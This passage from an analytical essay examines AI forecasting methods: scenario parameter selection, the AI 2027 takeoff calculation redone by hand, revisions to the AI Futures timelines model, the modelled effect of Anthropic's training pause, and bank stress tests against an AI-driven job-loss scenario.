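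*AI 2027* has the story and the calculations, but the team revised little of the text after making its later forecasts. A proper revision could change much more than the dates. Suppose a takeoff model, run with the ranges above, put Agent-4 in the autumn of 2029. By then the United States would have a different president, DeepCent would have had two more years to obtain chips, and Chinese spies might have stolen a different system. The writers would have to reconsider the committee's decision, and the modeller the lag.

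### Starting from the parameters

The Centre for Future Generations, which cites the climate pathways as an influence, built its AI scenarios in the opposite direction. Its team began with 25 parameters that could change important policy decisions, reduced them to nine, worked out which combinations made sense, and then wrote the stories.

The team tried to choose the nine so that they were as causally independent of one another as possible. It removed some parameters that were too far upstream, such as a global economic crisis that dries up funding for AI companies, because they matter mainly through their effect on something else. It removed others that were downstream, such as job losses, which follow largely from what AI systems can do. The published lists contain only 22 parameters and don't explain what happened to the other three.

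The team then used morphological analysis, a method that lists every combination of values and strikes out those that cannot or should not occur. Three of the nine parameters are enough to show how it works:

- There is a clear front-runner if one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.
- The American lead is narrow if the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
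- There is a safety agreement if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, adopt binding limits on the development of the most powerful AI.

Each parameter is either true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

| Clear front-runner | Narrow American lead | Without an agreement | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Possible: several American companies are close together and far ahead of China | Possible |
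| No | Yes | Possible: companies in both countries are close together | Possible |
| Yes | No | Possible: one American company is far ahead of everyone | Possible |
| Yes | Yes | Ruled out | Possible: an international project is far ahead of both countries |

The Centre for Future Generations rules out one combination, leaving seven, because it would require an American front-runner to be both more and less than a year ahead of China. An agreement removes the contradiction, because the front-runner can then be an international consortium.

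The combination in this example is impossible only if one assumes that America stays in front. If a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone, the American "lead" would be negative, and therefore less than a year. The Centre also defines a narrow lead inconsistently, as less than a year in its list of parameters but as at least a year in its explanation of this rule. Under the second definition, the forbidden world is one in which an American company is far ahead of everybody, which is possible. Readers can catch this error only because the Centre published both definitions.

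Nine parameters give 512 combinations, too many to examine one at a time, so the team looked for pairs and triplets of values to exclude. Excluding one pair removes a quarter of all combinations. Besides the rule about front-runners, the Centre describes three others. The first excludes worlds in which nobody has automated AI research and nobody has a reliable way to give very capable AI the intended goals, because the missing method matters less there. The second excludes worlds in which rivalry between the American and Chinese governments escalates without automated AI research, which the team considered unrealistic. The third excludes worlds in which anyone can download powerful models but no large-scale misuse follows. The team considered these plausible but less useful to policymakers.

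These four rules would leave 210 combinations. The team reached its first set of ten stories by grouping similar worlds and deciding which ones policymakers most needed to see, so most of the narrowing came from judgement. Some of the rules are judgements too. The Centre counts research as automated only when AI can speed up the whole process at least threefold, but in *AI 2027* China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, when AI has made algorithmic progress less than twice as fast. Kokotajlo and his co-authors evidently thought a government might start racing before it had proof that there was anything to gain.

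Yes-or-no parameters make the list manageable but discard information that matters a great deal in a takeoff. Research counts as automated whether it goes three times faster or 50 times faster. A lead counts as narrow whether it is two months or eleven, though a committee deciding whether to pause would treat the two differently. The team also dropped a parameter for a sudden takeoff, defined as a jump from half-automated research to superintelligence in under a month, because it mainly affects the chance of misalignment. Someone testing an emergency plan would want to restore that parameter.

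The Centre for Future Generations drafted each story year by year, then changed some of the endings after a group of 20 experts criticised them. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, and reviewers persuaded it to add a version in which the rivalry continues for years without a war. Two of the experts, Kokotajlo and Lifland, co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the Centre used that project's forecast of computing power as an upper bound for its own estimates. Agreement between the two projects is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

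The team assigned numbers last. It gave each story a growth rate for training compute, from 2.5 times a year in the scenario where progress stalls to 3.5 times a year in the one where it takes off, and reduced the rates over time. Computing power grows fastest in the takeoff scenario only because the team assumed it would. The team recommends paying attention to the differences between scenarios rather than any single value. Those differences are useful for comparing the stories, but they aren't evidence that any of the stories is right.

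The second set of numbers uses RE-Bench, a test of seven machine-learning research tasks on which a strong reference solution scores 1. The best AI score in 2024 was 0.75. In the takeoff scenario, the score rises by 0.2 to 0.25 a year until it approaches 1.7, where the Centre expects the test to stop being informative. The arrival of superintelligence adds only about 0.1. The scenario's two endings, one in which society flourishes and one in which humans lose control, have identical scores from 2029 onwards.

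## Running a takeoff model built around a story

*AI 2027* came with a model of its takeoff. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives a median estimate of about a year for AI to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. The main calculation is short enough to redo by hand, so readers can see which numbers the estimate depends on.

The takeoff forecast assumes, as the story does, that a company has a superhuman coder in March 2027, and estimates what would follow. Kokotajlo and Lifland used a separate timelines model to estimate when such a coder might arrive, so the takeoff forecast is not evidence for the year in the story's title.

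The next three milestones come from the story and are here called the superhuman AI researcher, the superintelligent AI researcher and superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that the first must work 30 times faster than the best human researcher while running as 30 times as many copies as the company has human researchers.

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how many years human researchers would need to build the next system if they had just built the earlier one but could not use it and got no more chips. They then estimated the progress multiplier at each milestone and used it to convert the human-only years into a shorter calendar time.

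### The calculation

Twenty human-only years would take two years at a constant multiplier of 10, but the multiplier rises during each step. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in a footnote that they interpolate it "exponentially", which could mean that it grows by a constant percentage per month or by a constant percentage per unit of research completed.

Take the version based on research completed. Let T be the human-only years, a the multiplier at the start of the step and b the multiplier at the end. When a fraction p of the work is done, the multiplier is a × (b/a)^p. A small slice of the work takes its human-only time divided by the multiplier at that moment, and adding up all the slices gives:

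calendar time = T / ln(b/a) × (1/a − 1/b)

For the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, T is 4, a is 5 and b is 25. Since ln(5) is about 1.61, the calendar time is 4 / 1.61 × (0.2 − 0.04), or 0.40 years. The table gives the calendar time for all three steps, calculated with the same formula at the medians and at both ends of the 80 per cent ranges.

| Step | Human-only years (80 per cent range) | Multiplier | Calendar years at the median | Calendar years across the range |
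|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (1.5–10) | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.15–1.0 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3–380) | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.04–5.9 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4–1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.004–1,700 |

At the medians, 118 years of human research take about ten months.

The published results show that this reading of the footnote is right. Kokotajlo and Lifland report medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years for the three steps. Growth by a constant percentage per month would give 0.32, 0.19 and 0.11, which is too low for the last two. The formula based on research completed matches the last two and gives 0.40 for the first, which is slightly too high. The 0.40 leaves out the 15 per cent chance, which Kokotajlo and Lifland allow, that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman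 researcher and the step takes no time. Including those cases lowers the median to about 0.34 years and puts the 90th percentile at 0.96, against 0.95 in the published forecast.

The same check reveals an apparent typo. The published range for the middle step is 0.04 to 56 years, but the formula gives an upper end of about 6 years. The forecast's latest date for that milestone, 2034, also implies about 6.

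Adding ten months to March 2027 gives January 2028, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for superintelligence is April 2028. The two dates can both be right because, when the time each step takes has a skewed distribution, the median of the total need not equal the sum of the steps' medians. A step that goes badly adds years to the total, while one that goes well saves only a few months.

### What moves the answer

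Halving every multiplier doubles every calendar time, so superintelligence would arrive about 20 months after the superhuman coder, in late 2028. Whether the multiplier keeps growing matters more. If it stopped at 25, the two later steps would take 0.76 and 3.8 years, and the whole takeoff would last almost five years.

At the medians, the last step contains four fifths of the human-only work but takes less than a fifth of the calendar time. The first step has only 4 of the 118 human-only years but takes almost half the calendar time, because AI is still helping little, so it is the step to study for a better central estimate. The extreme results come from the last step, where a million human-only years would take about 1,700 calendar years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this upper end is probably too high. It also assumes that nobody adds computing power in all that time, so it is best read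 as meaning that the step would not be completed with the existing chips.

The ranges are so wide because a small change in one guess can change the result much more. The 19 years, for example, come from a formula for diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that humans need 10 years of research in total to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and about 5 more to match the best one, which multiplies the total research by 1.5. They define the next gap as twice as large, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years. If the 5 years were 10, the same formula would give 60 years instead of 19. If they were 25, it would give almost 400, so a fivefold increase in the guess raises the result about twentyfold.

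The disagreement behind this guess is over r, the number of times the value of the AI's research work doubles when total research effort doubles. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central case implies an r of about 4. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 report on takeoff speeds influenced their approach, estimated 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule, the middle step would take roughly 90 human-only years, or 1.4 calendar years, with an r of 2, and about 520 human-only years, or eight calendar years, with an r of 1.2. They reply that Davidson mainly measures how much less computing power new algorithms need to match old results, and that this misses the value of abilities the old algorithms might never have reached. The objection is reasonable, but they also write that such abilities are harder to measure, so their higher figure rests largely on intuition.

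The multipliers have weaker foundations than their precision suggests. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways in which unlimited fast coding would help. A company could concentrate its chips on the most urgent project, run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they wasted computing time and test more variables at once. Multiplying their guesses for these effects gave 5.8, which they lowered to 5 and called "just a guess". (The scenario itself uses 4, which would lengthen the first step by about three weeks.)

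The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they set aside because it felt too high. Two other methods gave 26 and 24, and they settled on 25. One began with an informal survey in which researchers estimated how much they would slow down with a tenth of the computing power. The other began with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who estimated the effect of having 30 fast copies of everyone. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods multiply by the same 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. That factor and the tenfold rise from 25 to 250 both come from a survey of eight friends who work or have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

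A common objection is that automation can't speed up research by more than its slowest part allows. If AI can't help with a task that takes a tenth of researchers' time, the argument goes, research can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that an AI that chose much better experiments would learn more from each one, even if running them took as long as before. This refutes a fixed ceiling of ten, but it doesn't establish how much better the choices could become, and the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 depend on that.

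Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation varies the human-only years but keeps the multipliers fixed, a limitation they acknowledge. The published ranges, though already wide, therefore leave out a large source of uncertainty. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected slower progress, giving 0.55 years for the first step and one year for the second, about two and a half times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures.

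### When the story and the model agree

The milestones in the story fall in March, August, November and December 2027. The forecast puts them in March, July and November 2027 and April 2028. A reader could easily conclude from the similar dates that someone had tested the plot by calculation and found it sound.

The March date matches because the forecast assumes it. For the other dates, the order of work matters. Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast helped to space the milestones but otherwise mostly explained a story that already existed. The same people wrote both, and they chose the model's inputs by judgement when they already had a view of the answer. Someone who expects a one-year takeoff will tend to find inputs more believable if they produce that result, even without intending to cheat.

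The model's results could also hardly have conflicted with the plot, because their 80 per cent range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. A story set in 2035 or 2070 would have fitted too. Kokotajlo and Lifland more or less concede this when they write that, given their uncertainty, the story's dates are nearly as plausible as their medians.

The model is still useful, because it turns a vague dispute about whether takeoff would be fast into narrower ones, such as one over the value of r. But counting the story and the forecast as two pieces of evidence for a takeoff in 2027 would be a mistake. The evidence would be stronger if an outsider had chosen the inputs before seeing the dates, or if someone later measured one of the inputs.

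### The dispute over the timelines model

The companion model, which estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, attracted more criticism. It relied on time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. METR found that time horizons on coding tasks had been growing exponentially, so a simple forecast extends that trend until AI can complete tasks long enough for it to replace a programmer.

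The timelines model gave substantial weight to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date, almost regardless of where it starts. In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, with this curve as a main target.

Suppose the first doubling of the task length an AI can handle takes five months, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take only 50 months. An AI that can do one-hour tasks today would reach 2,000-hour tasks, about a working year, in 34 months. An AI limited to one-second tasks today would get there in 45 months, less than a year later, despite starting with tasks 3,600 times shorter. On an ordinary exponential curve, where every doubling takes five months, the gap would be almost five years.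 When doublings speed up this way, the measured ability of current systems has little influence on the result, though that measurement was supposed to ground the model in evidence.

Lifland replied publicly, accepting some of the criticisms and changing parts of the model, but he defended the superexponential curve and the value of publishing imperfect models. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor, gives the main argument for the curve, which is that some future AI will outperform humans on tasks of every length, so the trend must eventually reach infinity. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or how sharp it is, and a predicted date in the next few years depends on both.

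By August 2026 the team had come to agree partly with its critics. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists two "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, and different beliefs about the curve's shape can lead to vastly different dates.

### The AI Futures Model

The successor, released in December 2025, combines timelines and takeoff in one model. It runs many simulations with different parameter values and tracks how far AI can automate and accelerate research into AI software.

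The model begins with the automation of coding. Its milestone for this stage is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, which is similar to the older superhuman coder milestone. The model extends METR's trend, then adjusts it for a possible slowdown in the growth of chips, money and staff, for the help AI gives to research, and for a superexponential curve that users can switch off.

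Research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results, comes next. Automating coding can't fully automate research, because a company with unlimited programmers would still have limited chips for testing ideas. In the model, the time between an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher depends on how much fast coding helps, how good the AI's taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves.

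After that, human researchers are obsolete and the model simulates AI improving itself. Good ideas become harder to find, so each doubling of ability requires more research, but better research taste gets more out of each experiment. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling takes less time than the last and superintelligence can arrive within months. Otherwise, progress slows until the company gets more computing power.

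The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. The team says the old model had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. They also write that these changes to the model moved their views more than all the new evidence did. Anyone who had used the 2025 dates in a budget or a wargame would have been relying on a modelling choice that the team soon revised.

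Takeoff also looked slower than in the original forecast, where the median was roughly one year. With Lifland's parameters, the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year was 26 per cent, which he raised to 30 per cent based on his own judgement.

Lifland and Kokotajlo both weigh the model's output against their own judgement. In December 2025 the model's median for an automated coder, using Lifland's parameters, was late 2030. He moved it to 2032, mainly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes, and his 80 per cent range ran from 2027 to 2085. He had also adjusted the old model's median, from December 2028 to 2030. Kokotajlo wrote that his intuition still favoured earlier dates than the model's, but was probably wrong.

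### A year of revisions

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the dates more than a year earlier, and the August update made them earlier still.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | New model of research automation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress on coding tasks |
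| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Forecasts based on coding speed-up and revenue |

Some of the April shift came from data. METR had updated its tests, new AI models had continued the fast trend, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, lowering the requirement moved his forecast roughly six months earlier.

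The August method replaces time horizons with coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In its simplest version, the uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

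However, estimates of the current uplift vary widely. An internal survey at Anthropic averaged 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR itself considered too low. The simple method gives September 2027 if it starts from 4 and spring 2030 if it starts from 1.04. Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that time horizons, uplift and revenue all led to similar dates in the full model. The methods use different data, but the same three people chose the uncertain inputs for each, so their agreement is again weaker confirmation than three independent forecasts would be.

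Then an outside estimate implied faster progress than the model had predicted. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance by November 2026. They now all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

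One of their methods was to keep the model unchanged and discard every simulation that didn't match the 1.7. The remaining runs had a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. This is a sensible way to add new evidence, but it leaves few runs. In a typical one, AI in September 2026 already had the research taste of a median human researcher. If it did not, something else must explain the 1.7, and the February 2027 date loses its main support. When the runs also had to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates were later. Simpler extrapolations mostly pointed to the second half of 2027, with one in mid-2028. The team tried to find out why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

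Critics have focused on what happens after AI research is automated. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR studied progress towards automating AI research. Many people with longer timelines accept that this may happen soon, but they expect AI to need data from other fields before it can surpass experts there. METR's estimate gives them no reason to change their minds, yet the model treats surpassing those experts as one more milestone of the same kind.

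ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, tried out a version of this objection by building a variant of the model. It separates the skill of finding ideas that still work at large scale from the skill of judging whether they have any real value, which is harder to measure and so harder to train. If both skills improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, AI matches top experts in almost every field in June 2027. If judgement of real value improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. The slower rate is ronbodkin's guess, so the variant doesn't show that 2029 is more likely. It does show that one parameter nobody has measured can move the date by 20 months.

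### Using the model to judge a pause

In late November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company wanted to address safety and security concerns. In the announcement, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. He called this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

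The AI Futures Project ran the delay through its model and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the team thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

For a 42-day pause to cause a lasting delay of only two or three days, the most important condition is that Anthropic's research continues during the pause. A simplified calculation, which is not the project's own, shows the effect. It assumes that the delayed model benefits from everything researchers discover in the meantime, so the company loses only six weeks' use of a better research assistant. The lasting delay is then 42 days × (1 − old pace of research / new pace). A delay of two to three days means the new model speeds up research by only 5 to 8 per cent compared with the old one. The delay would be 14 days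 if the new model sped up research by 50 per cent, and 21 days if it doubled the pace. If all research stopped during the pause, the delay would be the full 42 days.

The result also depends on how much of the research engineers can use without a new pretraining run. If they can build most improvements into existing models through later training, the pause delays progress only a little. If the improvements have to wait for the run, the delay approaches six weeks. The team had recently changed its model to account for this wait, because software improvements need training before they have any effect. The result also depends on rivals. If another company would have reached the dangerous capabilities first, a pause at Anthropic alone might not postpone them at all, unless others pause too.

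A different policy works much better in the same takeoff model. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new AI model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. Lifland reports that the longer wait would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If companies followed the 14-day rule throughout the takeoff, the first milestone would come about two weeks later and the second about four weeks later. Unlike a single late start, the rule applies to every new AI model, including the later ones that would speed up research the most. Lifland calls it generous to assume that the 60-to-90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover even small improvements.

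Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. They explain that researchers keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Their results broadly match Lifland's, which is evidence that the model was run correctly but not that the model itself is right.

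The figure of two to three days is easy to misuse when judging whether the pause was worthwhile. Lifland and his colleagues want a much longer halt to AI research, followed by an international agreement, so a small number suits their case. Amodei's stated purpose was to improve the next model's alignment and the security of its weights, and the figure measures neither. A six-week pause could be a serious commercial sacrifice and give the security team valuable time, yet hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

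The estimate is also a difference between two versions of the same simulated future, one with the pause and one without, so some errors partly cancel out. If the model's takeoff comes a year too early in both versions, the gap between them may still be a few days. An error in how new models speed up research would not cancel out, and METR's estimate had called that part of the model into question three weeks earlier.

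## Testing the economy and the banks against an AI story

A takeoff model can estimate when AI will be able to replace office workers. A bank supervisor also needs to know whether those workers would default on their mortgages and whether the banks could absorb the losses. Central banks answer such questions with stress tests, which usually assume a recession. In 2026, investors and officials were also discussing a crisis caused by highly capable AI.

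### How a supervisory stress test works

The Bank of England tests the largest British banks every other year. The 2025 test covered seven, which together make 75 per cent of bank loans to the UK economy. It began with a story, set out in the Bank's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025), in which political tensions break up world trade, gas prices roughly quadruple and inflation reaches 10 per cent. Central banks raise interest rates to bring inflation down, and the world falls into a deep recession.

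The Bank's staff turned this story into five-year paths for the main economic variables. UK output falls by 5 per cent in the first two years. Unemployment peaks at 8.5 per cent in the third year, by which time house prices have fallen by 28 per cent. British shares lose 48 per cent of their value, and the Bank's interest rate peaks at 8 per cent. The timing of these changes matters as well as their size, because a bank earns income every year and so can absorb slow losses more easily than sudden ones.

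Each bank then estimates how many borrowers would stop paying and how much it would lose on each loan. It adds trading losses and penalties for past misconduct, and the Bank of England makes its own estimates as a check. The losses come out of the bank's capital, which is mostly shareholders' money. Supervisors measure capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. In the 2025 test, the seven banks' combined ratio fell from 14.5 per cent to a low of 11.0 per cent, according to the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025). No bank had to strengthen its capital as a result.

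Suppose a bank has £150 billion of loans, £100 billion of risk-weighted assets and £14.5 billion of capital. If 5 per cent of the loans default and the bank recovers 60 per cent of their value, it loses £3 billion. If it also loses £2 billion on trading and misconduct and earns £1.5 billion from its ordinary business, its capital falls by £3.5 billion to £11 billion, or 11 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Every further percentage point of defaults would cost it another £0.6 billion.

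To decide how bad the recession should be, the Bank of England starts from the worst 1 per cent of past changes in each main variable across advanced economies. It compares these with the 2008 financial crisis, then uses judgement to adjust them. For example, house prices fall less than in the previous test because the Bank no longer thought the housing market was overheated after the pandemic.

The Bank states that the scenario "is not a forecast of macroeconomic and financial conditions". This makes the exercise a mechanism stress test, so its result stays valid even if world trade never collapses. The Bank treats the result as one of several inputs when it decides how much capital banks need, rather than applying it mechanically.

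The method is harder to apply to an AI takeoff, because none has happened. Output and employment usually fell together in past recessions, so no percentile of past data matches an economy in which output rises while office workers lose their salaries. Someone has to choose the numbers for that scenario by judgement.

### The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis

The essay by Citrini Research and Alap Shah describes such an economy. As Lichtenberg summarises it, companies replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers with AI agents, then spend the savings on more AI, which replaces more people. In the essay's scenario, nothing naturally slows this "human intelligence displacement spiral".

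The damage spreads to lenders in two ways. People with excellent credit lose the salaries they needed to pay their mortgages, and the US mortgage market is worth $13 trillion. Customers of software companies such as Zendesk also cancel their subscriptions and use AI to write their own programs. Private equity firms bought many of these companies with borrowed money, and the companies default on billions of dollars of debt.

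By June 2028, when the fictional memo is written, US unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen by 38 per cent. The Bank of England's 2025 test also included paths for the United States, so the two scenarios can be compared.

| | 2008 financial crisis | Bank of England's 2025 test | The 2028 essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak US unemployment | 9.9% | 9% | 10.2% (June 2028) |
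| Fall in US share prices | 46% | 57% | 38% (by June 2028) |
| Consumer prices | – | Rise sharply | Fall |
| Cause | Housing and banking collapse | Trade and energy shock | AI replaces office workers |

The essay's unemployment figure is slightly worse than any in the other two columns, but its fall in share prices is the smallest of the three. By these two measures, supervisors already test banks against scenarios about as bad.

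A bank that passed the 2025 test could still be vulnerable to the essay's scenario. In the test, high interest rates hurt every borrower who has to refinance. In the essay, prices are falling, so a central bank would probably cut rates, which would help borrowers who still have jobs. The losses would fall on high earners with large mortgages, whom banks normally regard as their safest customers. If their professions never recovered, they couldn't simply wait for the recession to end.

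### What followed the essay and what it caused

Bloomberg partly blamed the essay for that week's fall in share prices, and Lichtenberg wrote that it "spooked markets". The timing fits, but it doesn't establish how much of the fall the essay caused, because share prices move every week and investors were also reading other news about AI.

A better test would compare the companies the essay named with similar ones it left out, in the minutes and hours after people began to share it. If Zendesk's listed competitors fell no further than other software companies, a general change of mood would be the more likely explanation. Investors can also sell without believing a story, because they expect other people to believe it. So even if the essay caused the whole fall, that would be evidence of its influence on investors but little evidence about unemployment in 2028.

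Official interest in the subject is also hard to attribute to the essay. On 5 March 2026, soon after the essay appeared, Bloomberg Law's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported that the Bank was planning to war-game an AI shock. The article mentions a different trigger, a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, after which concern about AI and the economy had "rocketed". The Bank had also warned about overpriced AI companies in December 2025, two months before the essay.

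### Citadel Securities' reply

Within days, Citadel Securities, a large American trading firm, published a rebuttal by Frank Flight. Flight mocked the idea of inferring future employment from a hypothetical scenario when economists struggle to forecast job numbers two months ahead. That is a fair objection to a forecast, but a scenario should be judged more on whether the mechanism it describes could work.

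Flight's evidence includes labour-market data from early 2026, when job advertisements for software engineers were 11 per cent higher than a year before and a survey found that daily use of generative AI at work was "unexpectedly stable". Lichtenberg says the essay treated software and consulting jobs as already collapsing. The advertisements are evidence against a collapse already under way, but much weaker evidence about 2028, because the essay's spiral depends on AI agents that were still improving.

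Flight's two arguments about the mechanism go further. The first is that companies adopt new technology slowly, then faster, then slowly again as the best uses run out, and that AI's ability to improve itself doesn't make companies reorganise at the same speed. The second is that replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power than companies use now, and the extra demand would push up the price of computing. Once AI costs more than a person for a given task, companies have no reason to switch. This limit is real, but where it lies depends on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run, and the two sides disagree about that.

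Flight also argues that higher productivity makes people richer. If AI lowers costs, prices fall, wages buy more and profits return to the economy as spending or investment. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would bring a 15-hour working week, but people chose to buy more instead. Flight says the essay could be right only if income from work collapsed completely and the owners of capital spent nothing.

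Some historical evidence also supports the other side. In Britain, output per person rose in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries while wages stagnated, a period that the economist Robert Allen named Engels' pause. Lichtenberg reports that Allen sees a similar pause in Britain and the United States since the early 1970s. These cases show that workers can wait decades to benefit from higher productivity. But stagnant wages are much milder than the sudden collapse in the essay, and spending did not stay depressed throughout either period.

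### Putting Ghost GDP into numbers

"Ghost GDP" is the essay's name for output that enriches the owners of AI but never circulates among consumers. Whether it could cause a slump depends partly on how much of their income the owners spend.

Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which workers receive 56 and owners 44. Workers spend 85 per cent of their income. AI then raises total income to 110, but wages fall to 44 and owners receive 66, so workers' share of income drops from 56 to 40 per cent. In general, if Y is total income, s is the workers' share, and workers and owners spend the fractions w and k of what they receive, then

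consumer spending = Y × (w × s + k × (1 − s))

The table gives the result for different values of k.

| Share of income that owners spend | Consumer spending before | Consumer spending after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.6 | 37.4 | −21% |
| 15% | 54.2 | 47.3 | −13% |
| 35% | 63.0 | 60.5 | −4% |
| 60% | 74.0 | 77.0 | +4% |

Consumer spending stays the same if owners spend about 46 per cent of their income, and falls if they spend less. Flight's condition is therefore too strict, because spending can fall even if owners spend a good deal and workers keep most of their wages. But the size of the fall depends heavily on the share of income that owners are assumed to spend. Setting that share at 15 per cent instead of 35 roughly triples the fall.

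Flight is more convincing about the rest of the economy. Someone has to buy everything an economy produces, apart from what piles up in warehouses. In the 35 per cent row, income rises by 10 while consumer spending falls by 2.5, so investment, government spending and net exports have to grow from 37 to 49.5, about a third. A boom in datacentre construction could provide that growth for a time. Without one, companies couldn't sell their extra output and would cut production. Total income would then fall too, causing a fairly ordinary recession that official statistics would show clearly.

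Falling prices also help consumers. In the same row, prices need to fall by only 4 per cent for households as a whole to buy as much as before. Workers would still be worse off, because their wages have fallen by 21 per cent, and those with mortgages would be even worse off, because their debt does not shrink when prices fall. A test that measures only the average household's purchasing power would miss these losses, as would one based on GDP per person.

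### When the spiral would feed itself

The essay also claims that layoffs cause more layoffs, without limit. Suppose AI moves $100 billion a year from workers' wages to owners. If workers spend 85 cents of each dollar and owners spend 35 cents, consumer spending falls by $50 billion a year.

The next step depends on how companies react to the lost sales. If they replace workers who earn another $50 billion, spending falls by a further $25 billion, then by $12.5 billion, and so on. Each round is half the size of the last, so the total moved from wages to owners approaches $200 billion, twice the original shock. The rounds would grow only if companies replaced workers earning more than two dollars for every dollar of lost sales.

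New jobs raise this threshold. If new kinds of work make up half of the lost wages in each round, companies would have to replace workers whose wages total more than four dollars for every dollar of lost sales. If new work makes up all the lost wages, the spiral doesn't start. The shock therefore has three possible outcomes: new jobs absorb it, it grows but dies out, or it keeps growing.

Speed matters mainly through its effect on these new jobs. People need time to retrain and companies need time to find uses for them, so a one-year takeoff would leave far more of the lost wages unreplaced than a twenty-year transition. A modeller can use this to check an equation for the spiral. If faster displacement makes the model economy more stable and nothing else explains it, the equation probably has a wrong sign.

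The example leaves out some forces that make a runaway spiral more likely. Companies also lay people off when they have fewer customers, whether or not AI can do the work, and banks with large losses lend less. But even a runaway spiral has a limit. If AI can do 60 per cent of tasks and companies eventually use it for 80 per cent of those, it takes over 48 per cent of all tasks (0.60 × 0.80). That would still be an enormous change, but the essay's claim that there is "no natural brake" is true only if AI's abilities keep growing and companies keep adopting them.

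### From lost salaries to unpaid loans

High earners have a disproportionate effect on the economy because they do so much of the spending. Estimates of the richest fifth of households' share of US consumer spending range from 47 to 65 per cent. If the share is 59 per cent and these households spend 6 per cent less, total consumer spending falls by 0.59 × 6, or about 3.5 per cent. The fall would be 2.8 per cent at the low end of the range and 3.9 per cent at the high end.

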